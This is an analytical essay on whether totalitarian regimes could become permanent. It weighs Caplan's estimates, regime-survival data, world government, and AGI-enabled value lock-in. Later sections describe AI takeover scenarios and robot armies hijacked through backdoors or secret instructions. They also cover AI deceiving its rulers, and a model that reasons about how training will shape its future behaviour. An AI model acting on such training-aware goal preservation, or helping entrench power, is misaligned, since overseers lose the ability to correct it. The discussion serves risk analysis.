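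Brain scans might identify those sceptics and keep them out of high office. New psychiatric drugs might make people more docile without making them much less productive. Caplan also cites evidence that genes significantly influence political orientation, so a regime might use genetic tests to bar people prone to critical thinking from joining the party. A more ambitious regime could try to remove such people from the population through selective abortion, sterilisation or murder, or by taking control of reproduction. After a while, there would be very little chance of a secret sceptic rising to the top.

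These methods have a weakness that Caplan doesn't discuss. Somebody has to decide what counts as loyalty, run the tests and act on the results, and that person may be corrupt, or may be a sceptic or a rival. A leader who wanted to promote allies could report that their scans were clean. The first testers would have to come from a party that nobody had screened. A gene that has some average effect on political views may also be a poor guide to what any one official will do in power.

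Longer lives for leaders would make succession rare or unnecessary. Caplan thinks that if medicine could have kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition forever, they would probably still be in power. Some rulers have shown interest in life extension. 80,000 Hours, citing MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life-extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

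But old age is only one way a dictator's rule ends. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, compared how often autocratic leaders lost power, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions. The rate was about 5% a year for monarchs and between 16% and 20% for the leaders of military regimes. At a constant 5% a year, even a monarch who never aged would last only about 20 years on average. Stalin and Mao were much more secure than the average autocrat, so they could have gained far more from long life. For most dictators, a cure for ageing would not help much without better protection against their own colleagues.

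Unlike Caplan, 80,000 Hours thinks surveillance could greatly help totalitarian regimes persist. Its later article on the subject lists three forces that have brought such regimes down: foreign competition, resistance at home and failed successions. Surveillance might make resistance almost impossible to organise. Ord also worries that automated monitoring could make regimes far more stable than past ones, although he notes that the internet and encrypted messages help rebels too.

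Part of this disagreement is about whom the regime would watch. Caplan is probably right that an ordinary citizen's diary was never much of a threat to Stalin. But a system that recorded every conversation between generals and ministers could expose a coup or a faction of reformers, and the brain scans Caplan discusses are also surveillance of the elite. Surveillance would help less against a reformer at the top. Gorbachev didn't need a secret plot to begin his reforms, because he already led the country.

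Caplan admits that the effects of future technology are hard to predict. Fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise, and genetic screening might one day prevent the birth of a future Stalin rather than a future dissident. He does not want to ban these technologies, because their benefits are enormous. He thinks it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk from the secret police in a thousand years. He proposes leaving individuals free to use the technologies and closely watching governments that do. If parents choose their children's genes, their choices will be about as varied as the parents are, but a government that chose for everyone could breed conformity.

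### The case against world government

Caplan considers world government the most dangerous political development because it would remove the free countries that have kept totalitarianism in check. In 2008 he thought it might arrive gradually and peacefully. The countries of Western and Central Europe had fought one another for centuries, then moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. Other regions might copy them, forming trading blocs and then political unions that could eventually merge. Problems that cross borders could also lead to world government. For example, a world environmental agency powerful enough to do its job would control much of every country's economic policy.

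The writer Robert Wright, who supports closer union, asks whether people would rather give up sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might very occasionally search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan replies that Wright considers only the best case. He also gives reasons unrelated to totalitarianism for keeping many governments. Governments that compete for people and capital have to treat them better, and when countries try different policies it is easier to see which ones work. Countries can also get most of the economic benefits of integration through free trade, which doesn't require a common government.

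Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than the present system does. It could presumably stop a tyranny in one country before it grew strong enough to threaten the others. Caplan accepts that a world government would begin as a democracy, since he thinks countries will only unite democratically. But he sees at least a modest chance that it would later turn totalitarian, in which case no free country would remain outside it.

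Bostrom also described an undemocratic route to world government, in which one country or bloc makes a breakthrough in something like nanotechnology or artificial intelligence and uses it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. If he is wrong, keeping countries politically separate offers much less protection, because a world state could arise without anyone voting for it.

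Bostrom and Caplan may be comparing different risks. Bostrom's suggestion concerns how likely a totalitarian world state is to emerge, whereas Caplan is more concerned with whether anything could end it. Suppose a democratic world government has a 10% chance of ever becoming totalitarian, and a divided world has a 20% chance of totalitarian conquest. The world government is then safer, even if both tyrannies would be equally permanent. Caplan's conclusion holds only if a divided world is unlikely to be conquered, and he thinks the chance is very low.

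By the time of the podcast interview, he had become more sceptical that a world government could form peacefully. He said it would be amazing to get one without a third world war, and that there were many more countries than fifty years earlier. This makes the danger more remote than his chapter implied. It also weakens his assumption that a world government would start out democratic, because one that emerged from a world war might be a dictatorship from the beginning.

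### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000. This is one of his five estimates, all of which depend strongly on the number of countries. He calls the exercise guesswork but thinks explicit numbers make disagreements clearer.

| What happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---:|
| No further assumption | 5% |
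| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The risk is 250 times as high with one country as with a steady number of countries. Control over genetic screening changes the risk by only a little over threefold.

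Caplan's estimates are hard to reconcile with his statement in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a single country would bring a 25% risk, and the overall risk is only 5%, the chance of the world ever becoming a single country can't be above 20%. By "world government" he might mean a loose federation whose members still count as separate countries. Otherwise, either the 5% is too low or the 25% is too high.

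Caplan estimated a 5% risk of a totalitarian regime that lasts 1,000 years or more, so a regime that fell after 1,200 years would count towards his figure. An older article by 80,000 Hours reports it instead as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", and says that the true risk is much lower because most long-lasting totalitarianism wouldn't be truly perpetual. The newer article quotes him correctly.

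That article, which Stephen Clare wrote in 2024, also makes its own rough estimate for the next century. 80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance that technology makes it possible for rulers to entrench themselves indefinitely, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

This is far lower than Caplan's 5%, partly because it covers a tenth of the time. If the same risk applied in each of the next ten centuries, the total would be about 3%. The two estimates also measure somewhat different things. Clare's counts only regimes that could last indefinitely, but it includes those entrenched in one large country without ruling the world.

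Neither figure is very robust. David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, reported that Clare's article had put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of its current figure. 80,000 Hours says it revised the article after feedback. Althaus thought it considerably more likely that such a regime would control at least a significant part of humanity's future. Estimates made by multiplying a few guesses together can change by a factor of a hundred, so they are worth checking against how long regimes have actually lasted.

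### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was 8 years for military regimes and also for personalist regimes, in which one man holds most of the power. Monarchies were the most durable. About 2% of them failed each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

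A regime with a constant 2% annual risk of ending has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. Caplan's 25% figure for a world with one country therefore requires a regime far more stable than the most durable kind of autocracy in these data. Even if every single-country world became totalitarian, a constant annual risk would have to be below about 0.14% for a quarter of those regimes to last 1,000 years. Caplan could instead expect most of them to be fairly short-lived and a minority to be almost invincible.

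These data don't test Caplan's account of succession very directly, because a party can hold power for many decades without remaining totalitarian. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy, so Iran since 1979 counts as one regime under two supreme leaders. Khrushchev's thaw and Deng's reforms would presumably also count as changes within a regime, although Caplan considers them the main ways totalitarianism ended.

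The results also depend heavily on how a regime is defined. Djuve and colleagues use a lower threshold for what counts as a new regime, and they count 925 regimes in the same countries and years for which Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. Geddes and colleagues treat the rule of the last two shahs of Iran, from 1925 to 1979, as a single regime, but Djuve and colleagues divide it at the foreign invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. A shorter average lifespan can therefore mean that regimes are more fragile or just that a researcher counts smaller changes.

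Succession causes collapse less reliably than the Soviet and Chinese examples might suggest. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so countries stay autocratic for much longer than any one regime survives. The median unbroken period of autocracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on which measure of democracy Geddes and colleagues used.

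### Whether old regimes are safer

We can't infer much about the distant future from an average failure rate unless we know how the rate changes as regimes age. An old regime may have eliminated its rivals and taught its subjects to obey, but it may also be weakened by debt, corruption and ageing leaders. The failure rate could fall, rise or stay about the same with age, depending on which effect is stronger.

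The average hazard rate can fall even if no individual regime becomes more secure. Suppose that half of all new regimes have a constant 2% hazard rate, like the monarchies, and half have a constant 13% rate, like the military regimes. The average rate is 7.5% at first. After 20 years, most of the regimes with the higher rate have ended, and the average among the survivors is only about 2.9%. The average never falls below 2%, so data like these would give no reason to expect a regime to last for thousands of years.

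Roman emperors provide some evidence that a ruler's risk of violent death can vary with time in power. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) analyses how long emperors reigned before dying violently. The times fitted a power law whose slope changes at certain points, rather than the exponential curve expected if the danger had been the same every year. Under a simple power law, an emperor's risk would fall with each year he survived. But this evidence concerns individual rulers, and the empire itself often survived an emperor's murder.

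The study of empires gives some support to the opposite view. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the territory of fourteen empires, from the Islamic Caliphate to Nazi Germany:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

Here x is the empire's territory, t is the time in years before or after its greatest extent, r is its underlying rate of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. Before the peak, t is negative, so the bracket is positive and the empire expands. After the peak, the growing burden makes the bracket negative, and the empire shrinks faster and faster. In the best fit for the British Empire, the burden grows by about 7% a year. Its Colonial Service grew at a broadly similar pace, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

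If large states become harder to run every year, a world state might break apart even without foreign enemies. But this equation can't show whether they do, because it makes every empire decline eventually, whatever the data. Roman and colleagues also leave out empires that don't suit the model. The Roman Empire had a long plateau before its decline, and the Byzantine and Ottoman empires repeatedly reorganised themselves. These states are among the most durable in history, and so the most relevant to permanence. They suggest that rulers can sometimes delay decline for centuries by reforming the administration. The model also measures territory rather than the survival of a regime, and an empire can lose its colonies but keep its government.

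### A world with no outside

All these states had neighbours, so none of the data can show directly what would happen without them. One approach is to divide the hazard rate into a part due to outside causes, such as invasion and demoralising comparisons, and a part that would remain in a world state. If outside causes account for half of the 2% rate for monarchies, removing them raises the average lifespan from 50 years to 100. If they account for 90%, the average rises to 500 years. They would have to account for 95% for the average to reach 1,000 years, and 99.9% for it to reach 50,000.

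Caplan told the podcast that a tyranny without outside pressure might last for thousands or even tens of thousands of years. For that to happen, almost every threat to the regime would have to come from abroad, directly or indirectly, or new technology would have to remove most of the others. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes most commonly ended through coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided, neither of which requires a foreign army. Caplan could reply that officials often reform a system because they have seen a better one abroad. That plausibly explains Gorbachev's reforms, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a coup by an officer who wants power, and such officers would exist in a world state too.

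However, a coup may not make anyone freer. Geddes and colleagues found that democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when force brought down an autocracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of cases without force. A totalitarian world could therefore go through a long series of coups and remain totalitarian even if no single regime lasted, much as a civilisation can be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust.

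Even so, each change of regime would be another chance to escape. If regimes lasted 50 years on average, and one in five gave way to a free society, the average wait for freedom would be 250 years. To extend that wait to tens of thousands of years, rulers would have to make coups extremely rare or ensure that almost every coup replaced one totalitarian with another. The absence of free countries might make totalitarian successors more likely, since plotters would have no existing free society to copy and no foreign democracy to support them.

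Tim Worstall, another commenter on Caplan's Econlib post, mentioned ancient states that faced little outside pressure to change and lasted very long, in Egypt's case for thousands of years. But Egypt had many dynasties and several periods of division, and its rulers couldn't supervise people's lives and beliefs as closely as a totalitarian state does. Egypt is therefore better evidence for the durability of a broad form of government than for that of a single regime.

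### Whether the rulers would want it to last

Another objection is that permanent tyranny would not serve the interests of the people running it. An evolutionary psychologist argues in the EA Forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* that both rulers and subjects would change over thousands of generations. Selection would favour any inherited trait that helped subjects evade or exploit the system. Children also differ from their parents, and an exceptional dictator's descendants are likely to be closer to average, so the ruling families' values and priorities would gradually drift away from the founder's.

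Biological evolution is slow, so this matters little over Caplan's 1,000 years, which is only about 40 generations, and more for claims about millions of years. One commenter replied that a regime could control reproduction, engineer people to be docile or keep the same dictator alive. The commenter also pointed out that multicellular organisms have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, even though some cells become cancerous. The psychologist answered that conflicts of interest usually lead to an arms race, in which a controller that never changes is an easy target and one that adapts may not keep its original goals. Whether AI could adapt its methods while keeping its goals fixed is a separate question.

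The psychologist also asked why rulers would go to this trouble. If they want goods and services, a sufficiently advanced society could automate the work, leaving no reason to keep billions of miserable subjects. Another commenter compared such subjects to farmed animals, which people might keep in terrible conditions permanently. The psychologist replied that people want the meat rather than the suffering, and will probably find ways to produce it without animals. Similarly, rulers who no longer needed human labour might let humanity die out, so the danger would be extinction rather than endless oppression.

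This is a good argument against a tyranny whose only purpose is exploitation. But some rulers want obedience, worship or the triumph of an ideology, which machines that do all the work would not give them. Others may continue mainly because they are afraid to give up power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators suffered exile, imprisonment or death after losing power, compared with 37% of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. A dictator who expects to die in prison has a strong reason to hold on, even if almost everyone would be better off under a freer system, and a world dictator would also have no other country to flee to.

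Lower-ranking officials could be trapped in the same way. Each might want the terror to end but expect the others to denounce whoever suggested it first, as in Alexander's example of the society whose members all hate its rules. Stalin's colleagues abandoned mass killing only after he died. Even then, they could make their own lives safer without giving up the dictatorship.

Elites usually gain security and comfort from change, and they can often have both without freeing anyone else. Their interests therefore make permanent terror less likely but do much less to prevent permanent rule. China's leaders gave up most of Mao's methods but kept the party in power. A world state that did the same might be tolerable, and so better than extinction on most views, but its officials would have less reason to want it to end.

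## How advanced AI could hold values and institutions in place

Every regime described so far depended on people. Soldiers could refuse to fire, officials could lose faith in the system, and a new leader could begin reforms, as Gorbachev did. If AI systems did the work of the soldiers and officials, a ruler might not need anyone's loyalty. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

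Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could make many different futures stable, so that early events determine which one civilisation gets. They contrast this with four other views of the distant future. On three of them, the outcome is more or less fixed already, because humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, because evolution will push intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest, or because moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. On the fourth, the future never becomes fixed, because nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the next thousand years.

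For AI to hold an institution and its values in place, someone has to record the values in enough detail to settle unforeseen cases, AI systems have to follow that record faithfully for a very long time, and the institution has to survive internal and external threats. The argument assumes AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lock-in might not be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since even a well-funded group might need further research to make its systems stable enough.

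### An exact record of values

Writing preserves some of what people valued, but rarely enough to settle new questions. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies have created. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a particular person's brain) or a new AI system that had spent a long time going through difficult cases with the institution's founders. The values it preserved could be as specific as reverence for one religion or as general as a rule that civilisation must make its decisions democratically.

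Digital records also need not decay. The simplest safeguard is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose that each copy of a given bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance of flipping between comparisons. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 comparisons. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven about once in 2 billion. The risk therefore falls much faster than the number of copies rises. Real hardware is also far more reliable than this example assumes.

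The calculation works only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also have to keep copies in many distant places and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the record.

Error correction protects stored data and ensures that programs run as written. But an AI system that runs without errors may still reach different conclusions after learning something new.

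### Keeping AI systems faithful

Nobody has fully solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman nevertheless suspect that AI could eventually be more dependable than people. Most people want things like survival, status and sex in addition to any goal they are assigned, whereas designers might build a system with no other goals. They could also test it in many simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts.

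A group that already dominated the world would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do today. Its systems would need only human-level ability, and it could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders', since one imperfect handover may preserve more than a long series of handovers between human generations. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge, rather than human regimes that come and go.

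The values of an AI system that starts out loyal might still drift. The system has to learn facts and revise its habits of thought to act competently. If its values are spread through those habits, as human values seem to be, learning could change them. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. For example, an AI that must preserve democracy would have to work out what democracy requires if half the voters were copies of one mind.

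The main remedy is to go back to the original AI. When a new or important question arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. Because the wording or order of the facts might influence the answer, the institution would brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case. It would reset AIs doing routine work to a tested state as often as possible. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies would supervise the AI doing it.

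Testing could miss a disloyal system that misbehaves only when it receives an input the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to recognise but extremely hard to find. The institution could supervise any system that receives an unprecedented input. If researchers ever learn to interpret a system's internal computations well enough, the institution could also search those for signs of disloyalty.

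If some argument reliably convinced fresh copies of an institution's AIs that its founders were wrong, an institution that feared change enough could prevent its AIs from ever hearing it. It could even ban philosophy, or halt all technological and social change so that no new situation ever arose. But if it stopped technology too early, it might never leave the Earth and would die with the planet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that all institutions willing to think hard about philosophy might eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could lock in very different values.

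Resetting and interrogating minds in this way could itself be a moral catastrophe if AI systems can suffer. That might deter a decent government, but an unscrupulous ruler could do it anyway.

### Disasters and rebels

Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, such a disaster would take a million years on average to occur. An institution run by AI could be harder to destroy, because diseases don't infect computers and nuclear power would keep it running if dust from an asteroid impact blocked sunlight for years. Complex life on Earth will probably end in one to two billion years, but by then the institution could have spread to other solar systems.

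Rebels would face an institution with overwhelming military and economic power. A strike could not hurt it, since loyal AI systems would do every essential job. People would have to attack it, and it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock for a year would have cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching everyone would cost $7 trillion a year, in an economy that AI might have made much richer.

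Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping to unclaimed parts of space. It might not need to censor anyone, because dissidents without weapons could not threaten it. Their main uncertainty here is computer security, because a single successful hack might do damage everywhere if one institution runs the whole world.

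They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have ruled out every cause of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which even a stagnant society could achieve. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

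These claims are about what is possible, and they assume that most of the economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not argue that anyone will do so, and perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could not change later. They also do not argue that lock-in would take much effort. Values might settle by themselves if people stopped ageing, technology stopped advancing, and AI served every goal equally well.

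### A constitution with an AI guardian

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, gives an example in which one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI and wants to keep a complicated constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It either lets this AGI run the country or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution, prevent anyone from making robots that don't, and consult the AGI when the rules are unclear. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the right goals.

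MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means. If judges could consult the ghosts but nobody could ever persuade them, the two men would literally be "governing beyond the grave", as Paine put it.

A single country could also do this within its own borders, and the lock-in would become global if that country later dominated the world. Rivals could do something similar by treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the terms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a treaty could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it. Countries might also make irrevocable threats, for instance to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating hurt them too.

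### Rulers, successors and the stars

Longer life alone would probably do little to keep most dictators in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. MacAskill imagines a more powerful method, in which Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might not work either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of a person might come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness, so Stalin's copies might be a danger to him.

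Rulers who were willing to die could instead choose their successors' values. A free society could also lock in its values if people gave the moral views of the day to their children or to the new minds they created. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designs its young to agree with it might lose that source of progress.

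People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who makes themselves unable to doubt their faith and a political extremist who chooses permanent devotion to a party. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to do the same. Some preferences would last because the person would have no reason to reverse the change, as when someone wants to obey a certain teacher and also wants to keep wanting this. The long-term danger is greatest if these people also hold power for a very long time.

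MacAskill adds several reasons why such arrangements might face fewer disruptions. At technological maturity, when civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can, no new invention could upset the balance of power. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid losing control by mistake. Concentrated global power would remove the pressure of competition.

Even a world with many powers could become permanently fixed if defence became much easier than attack. This might happen in space if nobody could profitably invade an occupied star system. Whoever was most powerful when settlement began could then claim stars and keep them indefinitely, or whoever was richest could buy them at auction. MacAskill thinks the race to settle space could start soon after AI began accelerating technology, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft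 to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. For ownership to be permanent, defence would still have to be easier than attack once technology was as advanced as it could get.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers don't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders secure 10 years in power, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether such a government lasts depends on how quickly its chance of failure shrinks from one period to the next. The table compares three governments that each have a 10% chance of falling in the first period, with each new period twice as long as the last.

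| Chance of falling in successive spells | Survives 10 spells (about 10,000 years) | Survives 17 spells (about 1.3 million years) | Survives for ever |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% every time | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% and so on (1/10, 1/11, 1/12, …) | 47% | 35% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A government has any chance of lasting forever only if its successive chances of failure shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. When they halve each time, the total is 20%. The fractions in the middle row shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

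However, a regime doesn't have to last for ever to do enormous harm. In the first row, each spell is 90% as likely to be completed as the one before but lasts twice as long, so it adds 1.8 times as many expected years. The regime's expected duration therefore has no limit except the end of civilisation, even though it is certain to fall eventually. Expected duration is unlimited in this way whenever each spell has at least an even chance of leading to one twice as long.

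These figures assume that each period of security helps rulers obtain a longer one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give some reasons why it might. Knowledge of how to build stable AI would accumulate, and the rulers could postpone deciding exactly which values to fix. AI might also compress so much upheaval into a few years that leaders would need far more stability just to live out their natural lifespans. Once they had built the basic systems, extending them might take little extra effort. On the other hand, a flaw in the AI that protects the rulers in every period could go unnoticed for centuries, in which case a long record of success would be little evidence that the next period would be secure.

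MacAskill thinks the point of no return may come before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in. For example, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the resulting world order includes AI-enforced institutions based on liberal ideas, the framers of the 1787 US Constitution will have shaped the very long-run future long before that technology existed.

### Whether effects wash out

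MacAskill argues that if AI removes most of the causes of past social change, the past is a poor guide to how much the future will change. Civilisation has always been in flux, he says, because people died, could not determine their successors' values, and could not build institutions that would reliably represent them after death. Inventions, mistakes, rebels and foreigners also kept disrupting their plans. He is replying to the many people who doubt that anything we do, short of preventing extinction, can predictably affect the distant future, because later events seem to eventually "wash out" the effects of earlier ones.

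He also argues that the objection undermines a reason many of its supporters have for preventing an AI takeover, namely their concern about its long-term effects. An AI that seized power would probably go on to build a civilisation, so they can call the takeover bad in the long run only if they judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. If they can judge that, it is hard to see why they could never judge whether one human-run future would be better than another.

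Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one is 63% within 1,000 years and almost 100% within 10,000. Lock-in could therefore be nearly inevitable in the long run even if it is unlikely in any given century, but this argument gives no basis for predicting which state it would be.

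MacAskill expects much of this to happen soon. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible values are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate could reflect either a moderate shift in the odds or a substantial risk of complete lock-in. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The expected variance would fall by a third if this century were certain to move the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. It would also fall by a third if the century had a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and a two-in-three chance of changing nothing.

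The risk of lock-in also depends on how likely people are to use the powers that advanced AI would give them. As evidence, MacAskill cites the long history of attempts to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Many rulers have tried to entrench themselves, but it is much less certain that AI would let them succeed for more than a few generations.

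### A world government by accident

Most of these scenarios require one group to become dominant. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project would have to decide whom its AGI should obey, and the obvious choice would be the project's own governing board. If the AGI then rapidly improved AI itself (an intelligence explosion), the board might soon control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Whether to give up this power would be the board's decision.

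Caplan's objection to such takeovers was that any breakthrough would soon spread. A toy calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows why that may not be enough. Suppose that the leader's economy grows as e^((t+1)²) and everyone else's as e^(t²), so that the others follow the same path but are always one unit of time behind. The ratio between the two is

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

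The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same delay would leave the ratio constant. If AI makes growth accelerate in this way, a rival could learn every secret after a short delay and still fall too far behind to catch up.

Caplan's objection would still hold if rivals could catch up by stealing the AI. According to Forethought, other countries could also demand access to its weights by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make computer chips. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, since its own government could watch it and seize control. The outcome depends largely on how fast, prolonged and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, which nobody knows yet. Caplan seems too confident that no monopoly could last, but a monopoly is far from inevitable.

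A coalition of governments would be harder for outsiders to stop than a single country, because it would have more military power and could include the whole supply chain for chips. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, since its members could resist one government that turned authoritarian. It recommends a temporary agreement that the members would have to renegotiate, with fixed voting shares so that no country could gain control by rapidly creating new citizens. Such a coalition reduces the danger from a single dictator but removes some of the outside pressure that, in Caplan's argument, could end a tyranny.

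### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Overcoming Bias, objects that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Firms, clubs, cities and nations could in principle last forever, but their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it, and it "rots". A commenter added that firms also decline from within as founders leave and useful knowledge is lost.

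Firms and nations are weak counterexamples to the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They change largely because new people join them, whereas an institution run by AI could keep restoring the same staff. Software is a stronger counterexample. An old program usually fails because the systems around it have changed, even though the program itself is intact. A regime could avoid this by preventing its surroundings from changing, but it would then have to give up new knowledge and better technology.

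The lost innovation could matter if the regime ever met a competitor. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to face expansionist aliens in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever" isn't at issue. A society that had suppressed innovation for most of that time would presumably be easy to defeat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely thing to end a very long lock-in, although a power that already held its territory might survive if defence were easy enough. But a billion years of tyranny, a thousand times as long as the million-year examples used earlier, would hardly differ from eternity for the people living under it.

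Hanson also doubts that any single AI project will suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world, the only one of MacAskill's scenarios that he thinks could produce a takeover. If he is right, the route described in *AGI and World Government* becomes much less likely, though countries could still agree to set up a permanent institution.

Hanson's most worrying point is that an authority strong enough to protect MacAskill's long reflection from competition between nations could itself lock in its values. He expects values to converge much faster under central control than under competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions to prevent worse ones from becoming permanent. Acknowledging the paradox doesn't remove Hanson's worry, because whoever keeps the future open would need many of the same powers as a tyrant.

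### When the army runs on software

Automation could also make dictators less safe. A general who plans a coup today has to persuade many people to take part, and any of them may refuse or inform the ruler. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a few people might take over an army of robots by inserting secret instructions or exploiting a hidden backdoor. A foreign enemy might use a cyberattack to take control of the robots, not just disable them. A dictator who doesn't understand the software must trust the people who do, and an AI that can run the secret police may also be able to deceive the dictator.

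This is a strong reason to doubt that the first AI-backed dictatorships would be secure, but a weaker reason to expect freedom, because whoever seized the robots would inherit a loyal army and a population unable to resist. One dictator might replace another, as in many past coups. The danger to the ruler might also fall if the regime survived long enough to find the backdoors and replace its human engineers.

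### What present models show

The argument for lock-in depends on AI systems that keep their goals, and researchers have begun to see models reason about how training might change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe finding this reasoning in transcripts of standard tests of a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally considered that a bad action might be reinforced in training, making similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to elicit the reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

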